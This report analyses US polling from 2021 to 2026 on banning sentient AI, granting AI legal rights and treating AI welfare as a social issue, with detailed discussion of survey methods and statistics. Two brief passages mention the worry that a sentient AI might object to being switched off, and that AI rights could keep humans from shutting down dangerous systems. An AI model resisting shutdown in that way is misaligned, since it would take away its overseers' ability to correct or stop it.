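# US public opinion on banning sentient AI, legal rights for AI, and AI welfare as a social issue

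## The surveys and their terms

Since 2021, researchers and polling firms have asked Americans what society should do about artificial intelligence that can feel. Most of the questions concern whether to ban the development of such AI, whether it should have legal rights, and whether the welfare of AI systems is an important social issue. Most of the evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the nonprofit Sentience Institute ran with samples of US adults in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. An academic survey from 2024 and two commercial polls cover some of the same topics with different questions.

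Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, collected their first answers in November and December 2021, so the 2021 wave is a baseline from before most people had talked with a fluent chatbot. In June 2022 the press took up a Google engineer's claim that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Sentience Institute, in *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, credits the LaMDA episode with alerting the public to the prospect of living with sentient AI. The first AIMS report came out during that dispute, on 27 June 2022, but its data were already six months old.

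The researchers originally wanted to track opinion over time and to compare concern for AI with concern for animals and the environment. They also wanted to guide their own work. If the public turned out to be much more hostile to AI rights than they expected, the sources of that hostility might be worth studying. These aims had little to do with chatbots. The ban question comes partly from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2021 called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificial systems with experiences of their own, because such systems might suffer. The legal-rights question belongs to a group of items that Pauketat and colleagues modelled on their institute's earlier measure of opposition to animal farming.

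Commercial pollsters came to the subject later and asked mainly about rights. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (Digital Minds Newsletter, 2026) describes a public argument that intensified in the first weeks of 2026. A Guardian editorial called legal personhood for AI an "ill-advised debate", and the historian Yuval Harari used an appearance at Davos to call for a global ban on such personhood. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that legal rights might prevent humans from shutting down dangerous systems.

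### What the words mean

In AIMS, respondents mark how much they agree with three statements. The first two are "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" and "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". The third is that the welfare of robots/AIs is "one of the most important social issues in the ...".

The AIMS survey tells respondents that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Neither intelligence nor the ability to talk about feelings is enough to meet this definition, though a system that could suffer would meet it even if it were quite stupid. "Sentient AI" means an AI system with that capacity, whether or not any exists. The survey defines "robots/AIs" very broadly, as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, now or in the future. Its examples include virtual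 copies of human brains, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of an uploaded person.

The third statement doesn't include the word "sentient", so respondents can answer it about machines that they think feel nothing. Pauketat and colleagues also didn't define "welfare" for respondents, because they wanted to keep the survey light and avoid imposing their own meanings. They concede that some people may have misunderstood the word. In this report, AI welfare means how well or badly things go for an AI system itself, if it can be benefited or harmed.

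Moral concern and legal personhood are easy to confuse. Moral concern is the view that how an entity is treated matters for the entity's own sake. Someone who objects to smashing a robot because it belongs to a neighbour, or because smashing things makes people cruel, hasn't shown moral concern for the robot. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, as people and corporations do. Either can exist without the other. A corporation is a legal person although nobody thinks it feels pain, and many people have moral concern for dogs, which aren't legal persons. So a respondent can consistently believe that sentient AI deserves kind treatment but should never own property or sue anyone. The AIMS statement mentions "legal rights" without specifying any, so each respondent has to decide whether it means protection from cruelty or something closer to citizenship.

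### How AIMS works

The respondents come from online panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) lists iSay (the panel of the polling company Ipsos), Dynata, Disqo and "other leading panels". Ipsos fills quotas for age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income, so that the respondents already roughly match the adult population.

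Weighting then removes most of the remaining mismatch. The researchers take population figures from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and apply a procedure called raking. If a sample has too few people without a college degree, raking gives each of them more weight until education matches the population figures. That upsets the balance on some other trait, such as region, so the algorithm corrects region next, returns to education, and repeats until every trait matches. Pollsters call a sample recruited and weighted this way nationally representative. The label covers only the traits used in the weighting, so raking on age and income can't correct for panel members who are unusually comfortable with computers, for example.

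The order of the questions matters too. In 2021, the statements on moral consideration, including all three above, came in the first part of the questionnaire, along with questions about AI as a threat or a servant. Respondents were asked whether they thought any AI was sentient, or ever could be, only after they had given their views on banning or protecting sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably implied that sentient AI was possible, which may have affected the answers of people who think it isn't.

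Respondents to the AIMS survey rate each statement on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral midpoint. People without a view can choose "no opinion" instead. The published figure for agreement is the percentage who at least somewhat agree among those who gave an opinion, so it is higher than the percentage of all respondents who agree. But when the researchers average several statements into an index, they keep the "no opinion" answers and count them as a neutral midpoint.

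Before seeing the 2021 data, the researchers preregistered their predictions, meaning they filed them publicly. Each prediction was an 80% credible interval, a range that the forecaster expects to contain the true result four times out of five. Four people made predictions, but two counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and two did not, and the main report includes only the first pair's predictions. Volunteers on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also made forecasts. Both groups expected less moral consideration for AI than the survey found. When Pauketat and colleagues call a result surprising, they mean compared with these forecasts.

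Sentience Institute has run two kinds of AIMS survey. The main waves repeat the same questions so that answers can be compared across years, and the 2021 and 2023 waves had 86 questions each. A supplement is a one-time survey with a different set of questions, and the 2023 supplement had 111.

| Wave | Answers collected | Respondents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | Published June 2022 |
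| Main 2023 | April–June 2023 | 1,169 | Published |
| Supplement 2023 | June–July 2023 | 1,099 | Published |
| Main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | Published February 2026 |
| Main 2025 | 2025 | Not known | No published results known as of October 2026 |

The two counts of 1,099 are a coincidence. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) is the only public source for the last row, and it mentions in one sentence that the institute ran another wave in 2025 "along with a supplement". In 2024 the institute also put the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to compare them with the panel sample. Those respondents are not part of the main wave.

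Sentience Institute gives its margin of error as about 3 percentage points. For the 2021 wave, with opinion evenly split, the arithmetic is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,232) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

Weighting slightly increases the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Pauketat and colleagues put the 2021 sample's effective size at 942, which raises the margin to 3.2 points. Since every wave has its own error, a change between two waves has to exceed about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The formula also assumes a random sample of the population. These respondents came from a panel of volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger by an amount that nobody can calculate from the data.

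Sentience Institute is an interested party. It describes itself as a think tank that does research "to build a better future for all sentient life", and it studies farmed animals as well as AI. In their 2022 report, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that advocates for sentient AI might achieve more in the near term by working to ban its development than by working on labour standards for it. They also publish their data and analysis code, so anyone can check the percentages. This is a good safeguard against misreporting, but it doesn't show whether a question was leading. The way to test for that is to compare the results with those of surveys run by others.

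### The other surveys

The closest academic comparison is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed the US public and AI researchers between 8 and 30 May 2024. The public sample came from Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation but not for education, income or region. Of the 838 people recruited, 12 failed an attention check (a question used to detect people who aren't reading) and one left before reaching it, so the analysis covers 825.

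For the researcher sample, 9,407 people who had published in 2022 at leading machine-learning venues such as NeurIPS and ICML received email invitations, and 582 (about 6%) took part. The emails revealed only that the survey was about AI, so the low response rate is less worrying than it would be if they had advertised a survey about machine consciousness.

Dreksler and colleagues asked about "subjective experience" rather than sentience. They defined it for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", whether by perceiving things or by feeling pleasure and pain. This is broader than sentience in the AIMS sense, because it includes an AI that sees colours but neither enjoys nor minds anything. The case for banning such an AI out of pity would be much weaker.

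The response format also differs. Respondents used a five-point scale with a neutral middle and an "I don't know" option, and each saw a random seven of the fourteen statements on governance and risk. About half the sample answered each of these statements, so the margin of error is near 5 points.

Funding came from New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund. The team declares no competing interests, though some of its members have taken public positions on the subject. Two of them, the philosophers David Chalmers and Jeff Sebo, co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which argues for precautions if there is a realistic possibility that an AI system has subjective experience.

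The Voters' Voice Poll of 1–4 June 2026 used a forced-choice item, in which respondents pick between opposed statements instead of rating a single one. They could choose that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, that advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, or that they were not sure. The item referred to advanced AI but did not specify that it can feel. The polling firm Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people, all registered voters, and the news outlet The Center Square reported the results in *Poll* (2026).

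The party groups that The Center Square lists for the poll add up to 2,225, which leaves 360 respondents unexplained. In *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, Rowland reported that an earlier edition weighted Republicans, Democrats and independents separately and had a margin of error of 2 points. The June edition probably used the same method. Mike Noble, the polling firm's founder, gave The Center Square his own view, saying that AI "needs to be a tool".

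The polling firm Verasight sponsored its own *2025 August AI Survey* and questioned 1,519 US adults. Despite its title, the survey ran from 3 to 8 September 2025. Verasight recruits its panel partly through random samples of postal addresses and random text messages, which provide a better basis for a margin of error than volunteers alone. On legal rights, respondents could choose human-like rights, limited rights for some very advanced AIs, no rights or "not sure". The Center Square's survey did not offer the limited-rights option.

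Verasight put that question to only 353 people, all of whom had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support, according to *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*. The margin of error is 6.8 points. More important, these users may well see AI's standing differently from everyone else, and weighting their answers cannot produce a national figure.

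## What Americans believe about AI sentience

Fewer than one American in five thinks that any existing AI is sentient. About twice as many think that AI could be sentient one day. People can combine these beliefs with almost any view of when AI will become sentient and which mental faculties it already has. For example, someone may be sure that a chatbot reasons but feels nothing, or may think sentient AI is possible in principle but not expect it for a thousand years.

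### Sentience now and in principle

The main AIMS waves include one question on whether any current AI is sentient and another on whether AI ever could be. Respondents can answer yes, no or "not sure". The 2023 figures below come from Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), and the 2024 figures come from Pauketat and colleagues.

| Belief | Year | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 2023 | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
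| Some existing AI is sentient | 2024 | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 2023 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 2024 | 35% | 25% | 40% |

Both beliefs became slightly less common, but chance could easily produce changes of this size. With about 1,100 people in each wave, the margin of error is about 3 points for the change in belief that sentient AI exists and about 4 points for the change in belief that it is possible. The 2024 percentages are unweighted, but this probably matters little, because the panel sample was already close to the census figures and weighting reduces its effective size only from 1,099 to 1,023. Chatbots became much more capable between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, but there is no sign in these answers that the improvement persuaded more Americans that the machines feel anything. The data do not cover changes in opinion since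 December 2024.

Nearly four in ten respondents chose "not sure" each time. The figures in the table include them, but the published AIMS figures for agreement with a policy do not. Excluding them would raise the 2023 share who think sentient AI exists from 19% to 31%, and the share who think it possible from 38% to 62%. Neither base is the correct one, but comparing the 19% with a policy figure that excludes "not sure" responses makes belief that sentient AI exists look less common than it is.

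It is unclear which AI people have in mind when they say that some AI is sentient. Anthis and colleagues also asked about ChatGPT by name in 2023, and about 10% called it sentient, roughly half the share who thought that some AI was. The rest may have been thinking of a humanoid robot or a system they believe a company is keeping in its laboratory, since the AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" is broad enough to include either. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of 5,119 adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Pew first asked this question in February 2026, so the share who would have named chatbots in 2021 or 2023 is unknown. If people now picture chatbots instead of film robots, the percentage who say some AI is sentient could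 stay stable even though the kind of AI they mean has changed.

The survey presented the policy statements first, which may have inflated belief that sentient AI is possible. Even so, Sentience Institute found that fewer Americans held this belief in 2021 than the Metaculus volunteers had forecast. The volunteers had also underestimated how much moral consideration Americans would give AI.

### When people expect it

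In 2023, the median AIMS respondent expected sentient AI in five years. Anthis and colleagues report that 10.0% thought AI would never be sentient. In the 2024 wording of the question, respondents are asked to guess the number of years until robots/AIs are sentient.

A median estimate of five years is surprisingly short, given that only 38% of Americans say sentient AI is possible. The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Respondents were asked to guess when robots and AIs will be sentient, on the assumption that they will be. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of sentient AI ever existing can still answer "5", and that answer counts the same as one from someone who is certain. The median therefore doesn't measure how likely people think sentient AI is.

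Comparisons over time are even less reliable, because the researchers changed the wording of the forecast question between 2021 and 2023, which could explain any difference between the two medians. Sentience Institute also found that Americans thought sentient AI within the next 100 years was more likely in 2023 than in 2021, which is better evidence that expectations rose. That is a much weaker claim than that Americans expect sentient AI by 2028.

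In their May 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues handled forecasts more carefully by asking some respondents for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a fixed date. The table shows the results for the public and for the AI researchers who took the same survey.

| AI with subjective experience exists | Public, median | Public, mean | AI researchers, median | AI researchers, mean |
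|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 16% | 1% | 12% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 36% | 25% | 34% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 58% | 70% | 61% |
| Never | 25% | 37% | 10% | 29% |

The typical member of the public therefore thinks that AI with subjective experience is very unlikely to exist already, has less than an even chance of arriving within ten years, and will more likely than not exist by the end of the century. These estimates imply a much later date than five years. Part of the difference could come from the samples, since fewer people on Prolific than on the AIMS panels believe that sentient AI exists. The definitions should have the opposite effect, because subjective experience is a broader notion than sentience, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may become more sceptical when a definition emphasises pleasure and pain, as the AIMS definition does. The gap most likely arises because one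 survey collected guesses at a date and the other collected probabilities.

The median of 5% in the first row is compatible with the 17% to 19% of AIMS respondents who think that sentient AI exists. If most people put the probability near zero and a minority put it high, the median will be low. The mean of 16% is higher because it reflects that minority. Answers to the same question varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 24 points.

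Other respondents instead named the year by which the probability would reach a given level. The public's median answers were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The earlier dates roughly match the table, but the later ones don't. People who gave probabilities put the chance at only 60% by 2100, 25 years after the other group's median year for 90%. Dreksler and colleagues point out that respondents who had to name years couldn't answer "never", which may have led to earlier forecasts. Someone who thinks the probability will never exceed 50%, for example, couldn't give an accurate year for 90%. Some evidently dealt with this by naming years in the distant future, since the mean year for a 50% chance was 2179, more than a century after the median.

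Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the public's and AI researchers' median forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. The researchers were less inclined to think that it never would. Members of the public rated their confidence in their own answers at 52 out of 100 on average. Both groups tended to think that other people expected AI with subjective experience sooner than those people did. Perhaps this is because the press often reports bold claims about conscious machines, though the survey contains no direct evidence of this.

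### Thinking and feeling

AIMS measures what psychologists call mind perception, the degree to which a person attributes mental faculties to an entity. Respondents rate current AI from 0 to 100 on four capacities: thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings. These ratings cover more than a yes-or-no question about sentience. Anthis and colleagues found that respondents rated AI higher on thinking and rationality than on emotions and feelings, as one would expect of people judging a calculator, a chess program or a chatbot.

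Pauketat and colleagues average the four ratings, two for thinking and two for feeling, into an index, and its unweighted mean in the 2024 panel sample was 45.6. This mean doesn't show how much capacity to suffer people attribute to AI, because ratings of 65 for thinking and 26 for feeling would produce roughly the same figure. Still, the feeling ratings can't all have been close to zero. If they had averaged zero, the thinking ratings would have needed to average 91. Many people who don't say that AI is sentient must therefore be willing to attribute a little emotion to it when they answer on a scale.

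In 2021, the institute's researchers predicted lower ratings than people gave, and mind perception rose further between 2021 and 2023. In the 2024 data, people who read and watched more material about AI tended to attribute more mind to it. Stories about robots may make people see minds in machines, or people who already see minds in machines may enjoy the stories more.

A majority of the public in the Dreksler survey also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, serve as a judge or write complex books. There was no capability on the survey's list that a majority of AI researchers thought required it. The public's view makes belief in AI experience depend partly on how well AI performs. Someone who holds this view and then meets an AI that is an excellent therapist must either conclude that the AI has experiences or stop believing that therapists need them.

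Most people can avoid the choice for now, because they think AI is worse than people at conducting therapy. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how AI compares with professionals at a range of tasks. Only 24% thought AI was at least equal to people at conducting therapy, while 55% thought it was worse. The share who thought it at least equal was 20% for judging court cases and 33% for writing novels. When respondents were asked about a decade from now, the figure for therapy rose only to 28%. No survey has put both sets of questions to the same people, so we can only guess how many reason in this way.

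National polls in 2026 have dealt mostly with competence, trust, regulation and jobs. Rainie and Husser (2026) came closer to the subject of sentience in *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey of 1,000 people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. They asked whether AI can think and reason, whether it makes moral judgments and whether it cares about the respondents' well-being. Such users made up 27% of the internet-using adults whom YouGov screened for the survey in May 2026, and 66% of the daily chatbot users. Because the survey excluded people who don't use AI or use it only for work or searching, its results can't be used as a national estimate of what Americans believe about AI minds.

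### Two-thirds of people, or the level of an ant

Two widely cited findings on whether people see AI as conscious seem to conflict. Colombatto and Fleming (2023) surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, and about two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. In the experiments behind *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people attributed very little consciousness even to imagined future systems that no one could tell apart from humans, rating them on average at about the level of an ant.

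Chance can't explain this gap, because the margin of error for two-thirds of 300 people is about 5 points and the experiments had 3,455 participants in total. The difference in technology can't explain it either, because it should work in the opposite direction. If most people think the ChatGPT of 2023 is conscious, they should think the same of a system with a human face and flawless human behaviour.

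The scales are part of the explanation. Colombatto and Fleming asked about "phenomenological consciousness", meaning experiences such as feelings and sensations. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 (certain it had no such experience) to 100 (certain it had). The two-thirds figure counts everyone who answered above 1, so it includes people who answered 5 as well as people who answered 95. The ant comparison uses average ratings, which can be very low even if most people answer above the minimum.

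Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's consciousness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90. Seven of them gave more than the lowest rating, 1, so a survey could report that 70% attribute some consciousness to the chatbot. The mean is 17.8, which is consistent with deep scepticism, and the median is 5, similar to the one Dreksler and colleagues found for 2024. If asked for a yes or no, perhaps only one or two would say yes, which is close to the share of firm believers in AIMS. The published results can therefore differ without the public holding contradictory views or the samples containing very different people.

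Any scale of this kind is also ambiguous. A rating of 20 might mean "I think there is a 20% chance that it is conscious" or "I am sure that it is slightly conscious". Live Science described the scale as one of certainty, but a comparison with an ant, a chimpanzee and a human is more naturally about how conscious each one is. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is probably unconscious but isn't certain has a reason to avoid the bottom of a certainty scale, but that doubt is no reason to place ChatGPT above an ant.

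The comparison with animals may also give readers a reference point for interpreting ChatGPT's rating. A score of 20 out of 100 seems less significant if the same people would give a chimpanzee a much higher one. But many people think ants have some slight experience, so an average rating at the level of an ant doesn't mean people firmly reject the idea that ChatGPT has any.

The two studies also put people in different situations. The earlier one concerned ChatGPT, a real product that many participants had presumably talked with, while participants in the later one had to imagine encounters with a future machine. Real conversations contain cues that a description may not convey. According to a research review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people perceive more experience in a language model that uses an emotional tone, refers to its own past or admits that it might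 be wrong. Colombatto and Fleming also found higher ratings among people who used such systems more often, which is consistent with the link between exposure and mind perception in AIMS. Frequent use may make people perceive more of a mind in a chatbot, but it is equally possible that people who perceive more of a mind in it use it more.

The earlier study found that most people in a sample of 300 did not completely rule out AI consciousness, which is different from believing that AI is conscious. Some accounts of the study go well beyond this result. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". The AIMS answers from the same year don't show widespread belief either, as 42% said that no current AI is sentient and most of the others were unsure.

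The later experiments give a better idea of what might change people's minds. Human-like behaviour had surprisingly little effect, given that the imagined systems already matched humans in behaviour, appearance and function. Ratings rose when the AI had a body, when it was a perfect digital replica of a person's brain, and when the participant formed an emotional connection with it. They rose most when a human in the story gradually turned into an AI while keeping their memories and other psychological traits. People seem to care where a mind came from, and to be much more willing to see a machine as sentient if it used to be a person. If so, better chatbots may do less to spread belief in sentient AI than their makers or critics suppose, because a better chatbot is still a company's product.

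Expert endorsement raised the ratings too. This fits a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which most of the public rated the views of technical AI researchers, of neuroscientists and psychologists, and of AI ethics researchers as very or extremely important in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience. Experts might therefore move public opinion a long way if they agreed, but the AI researchers in the same survey disagreed widely, and their estimates for 2034 had a standard deviation of 32 points. The median member of the public gave only a 60% chance that humans would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience.

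The average rating in the later experiments is also a poor guide to what any one person thinks, because many participants rated the more advanced systems near the bottom of the scale and others rated them near the top. The researchers suggest that opinion could diverge sharply as AI becomes more capable and more like us. The AIMS figures up to 2024 don't yet show this, since the shares answering yes and no barely moved. But almost 40% of respondents were still unsure and could move to either side.

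## Support for banning the development of sentient AI

Among AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, a majority supported banning the development of sentient AI in 2021 and in every AIMS survey with published results since. In 2021, 42% of respondents weren't sure whether AI could ever be sentient, but only 17% declined to give an opinion on a ban, so at least about a quarter of the sample had an opinion on banning something they weren't sure was possible.

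The statement is "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Respondents in all four surveys rated the same words.

| Survey | Agree, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|
| Main 2021 | 57.7% |
| Main 2023 | 61.5% |
| Supplement 2023 | 69.5% |
| Main 2024 | 66% |

The 2021 result comes from Pauketat's *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports both 2023 results, and Pauketat and colleagues report the 2024 result.

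The figure usually quoted is 69%. It comes from the supplement, where more of the other questions concerned dangers to humans, and isn't part of the repeated series. It is easily mistaken for part of that series because Anthis and colleagues report it in their abstract close to the 38% who support legal rights, a figure that comes from the main wave and so from different people. Sentience Institute rounds the supplement figure to 69% in one part of a blog post and to 70% in another. Comparing it with the 2021 result gives a rise of almost 12 points in about a year and a half, whereas the repeated series rose by less than 4.

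All these percentages leave out the people who chose "no opinion", and on this statement that matters. Of the four agree-disagree statements for which Pauketat gives the "no opinion" share in 2021, the ban had the highest, at 16.9%. Putting those people back gives:

57.7% × (1 − 0.169) ≈ 48%.

On that base, 48% of the 2021 sample supported a ban, 35% opposed it and 17% had no opinion. If the same share had no opinion in 2024, the 66% support for that year would become about 55%, which is still a majority.

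Forecasters greatly underestimated support for a ban. In early March 2022, before the institute published its data, 35 volunteers on Metaculus predicted the 2021 result. Their median forecast was 24.4%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 13% to 38%. Some may have been predicting the share of all adults, but even that was 48%, about twice the median forecast. The forecasters were much more accurate about fear of AI. They expected 66% of Americans to agree that AI may harm future generations, and 69% did.

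### Has support risen?

The standard error of a change between two waves measures how large a difference chance alone typically produces. For percentages p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the formula is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

For 2021 to 2023, this gives:

√(0.577 × 0.423/1,232 + 0.615 × 0.385/1,169) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

Support rose by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the true change (the observed change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.1 to 7.7 points, which just includes zero. From 2021 to 2024, support rose by 8.3 points, more than four times the standard error, which was again about 2.0 points.

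This calculation is too generous because it counts people who gave no opinion and ignores the information lost in weighting. A stricter version uses the effective sample sizes for 2021 and 2024 (942 and 1,023) and removes 17% of each sample for "no opinion". The table assumes that weighting reduced the effective sample size as much in 2023 as in 2024, and that the "no opinion" share stayed at its 2021 level.

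| Change | Points | 95% range, full samples | 95% range, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | +3.8 | −0.1 to 7.7 | −0.9 to 8.5 |
| 2023 to 2024 | +4.5 | 0.5 to 8.5 | 0.0 to 9.0 |
| 2021 to 2024 | +8.3 | 4.4 to 12.2 | 3.6 to 13.0 |

Either step of the increase could be mostly chance, but the rise over the whole three years is very unlikely to be, unless the kind of person who joins these panels has changed in a way the weighting doesn't correct.

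Anthis and colleagues instead tested the change from 2021 to 2023 by comparing average answers on the six-step scale, and found p = 0.046. If opinion had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large in 4.6% of such comparisons. They prefer averages because a percentage leaves out how strongly people agree. A person who moves from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" raises the average but not the percentage who agree, so a test of averages can detect smaller shifts. But an average can also rise because existing supporters agree more strongly, even if there are no new supporters.

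The main survey has 86 questions, so about four would pass the usual cutoff of p = 0.05 even if opinion had changed on none of them. Anthis and colleagues therefore adjusted their results to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the changes declared significant, to 0.1. The adjusted value for the sentience ban was 0.1005, just above the limit. It was the only change that was significant before the adjustment but not after.

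Missing the threshold by 0.0005 makes no substantive difference, but a result this close is weak evidence on either side of it. The researchers left the qualification out of their abstract, where they wrote that people "became more opposed to building digital minds". For the sentience ban, that was a reasonable guess in 2023, and the 2024 wave makes it much more convincing.

It is less clear why support rose. Belief in sentient AI didn't spread, so it can't explain the rise. The share of respondents who thought that some AI was already sentient was 18% in 2021 and 17% in 2024, and the share who thought that sentient AI was possible was 35% in both years. Fear of AI did grow, at least up to 2023. The share who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%, the share who thought it may harm people in the USA rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and the share who thought it may harm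 "me personally" rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. All three increases were statistically significant.

### Protecting the machines or protecting people

The statement doesn't specify a reason for the ban, and AIMS respondents didn't have to explain their answers. Some supporters may want to prevent sentient AI from suffering, while others may not want humans to live alongside it. These two groups would probably disagree about many other questions, including what to do if a company built a sentient AI anyway.

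Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for the sake of the machines themselves. It would last until 2050, as Sentience Institute notes, and cover research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He reasons that suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, whatever they are made of. Nobody knows which physical or computational arrangements give rise to suffering, so engineers could produce it without intending to or noticing. Software is also easy to copy, so they could repeat one mistake in a very large number of systems. Since a being that is never created can't be harmed by that decision, it seems better to wait until we know more.

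People who are confident that machines can't feel will object to this argument because they think a moratorium protects nobody. Those who think machines can feel may ask why suffering should count for so much more than happiness, since a sentient AI could have a very good life. AIMS respondents read a definition of sentience that mentions both. The argument therefore needs a reason to think either that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or that early sentient systems would mostly be miserable. A ban would also hold back science, but less than it may seem, because companies could still build intelligent systems that feel nothing.

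An AI that feels nothing can be just as dangerous as one that does, so human safety is an odd reason to ban sentient AI in particular. People who want the ban for that reason must think that feelings make a machine more dangerous, perhaps because it would have wants of its own or would object to being switched off. Many Americans seem to think something like this. In the May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed.

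AIMS provides an indirect test of the two motives because it includes other bans plainly meant to protect AI. In the main 2023 wave, 56.0% supported a global ban on developing applications that put the welfare of robots/AIs at risk, 49.2% supported a ban on using sentient AI in medical experiments without its consent, and 47.9% supported a ban on using it for labour without its consent. Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in any of these since 2021. If pity were the main reason for opposing the creation of sentient AI, one would expect these bans to have at least as much support as a ban on creating it. They had less, although someone who supports the ban on creating it could reasonably think that it makes the others unnecessary.

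A person can also have both motives. In the same wave, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, so many respondents must both hold that view and support the ban.

### Bans on other things

People are no more willing to ban sentient AI than to ban technologies that create no new beings that can suffer, which suggests that Metzinger's reasoning does not lie behind most of the support. In 2023 the institute asked about four other bans, two in both surveys and two only in the supplement.

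| Ban on developing | Main 2023 | Supplement 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentience in robots/AIs | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | not asked | 64.4% |
| Artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | not asked | 62.9% |

All five bans have majority support. In both surveys, the most popular are those on hybrids and enhanced humans, and concern for artificial minds can't explain that support. An AI-enhanced human is a person who can already suffer and who presumably chose the enhancement, so people must want to forbid it for some reason other than fear of creating a new victim.

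Sentience Institute suggests that support for these bans may reflect a general sense that advanced AI is risky. People may also feel that faculties like sentience belong to humans and resent the intrusion, worry that the new beings will take control, or prefer things as they are. The institute also mentions possible "substratist" prejudice, meaning prejudice against minds because of the material they are made of. These explanations all point to a wider aversion, which is consistent with the 59% of respondents to the supplement who opposed uploading human minds to computers. An uploaded mind would be a copy of a person, so opposition to uploading looks more like discomfort with mixing minds and machines than a judgment about any particular danger.

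The institute warns against taking the results on hybrids and enhancement at face value. It didn't define either term for respondents, and it can only presume that they were picturing something more futuristic than a hearing aid with AI in it. Respondents did see a definition of sentience, which removes some of that doubt from the results on banning sentient AI. The worry about general aversion remains, and it applies to sentient AI as much as to cyborgs.

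In the supplement, 69.5% supported banning sentience in AI and 62.9% supported banning smarter-than-human AI, although most public warnings about catastrophe in the spring of 2023 were about intelligence. This suggests that support for the sentience ban isn't only fear of powerful technology, and that people may object specifically to machines having feelings. But the two statements also differ in wording. The one about intelligence uses the technical term "artificial general intelligence", which the survey left undefined, and some respondents may have withheld support because they weren't sure what it meant.

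### What predicts support

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 supplement to study who supports bans. They combined related questions into scores, most on a scale from 1 to 7. The ban score averages responses to three statements about banning AI sentience, smarter-than-human AI and large data centres. Another score measures support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. They treat bans as "strong" regulation and slowdowns as "soft".

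The researchers expected four things to predict these attitudes. Perceived risk is the average response to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. Trust in government covers trust in governments as a part of the AI system and the belief that they have the power to regulate AI effectively. Trust in AI companies includes the belief that their developers put safety before profits and can control what they build. Trust in AI systems covers chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

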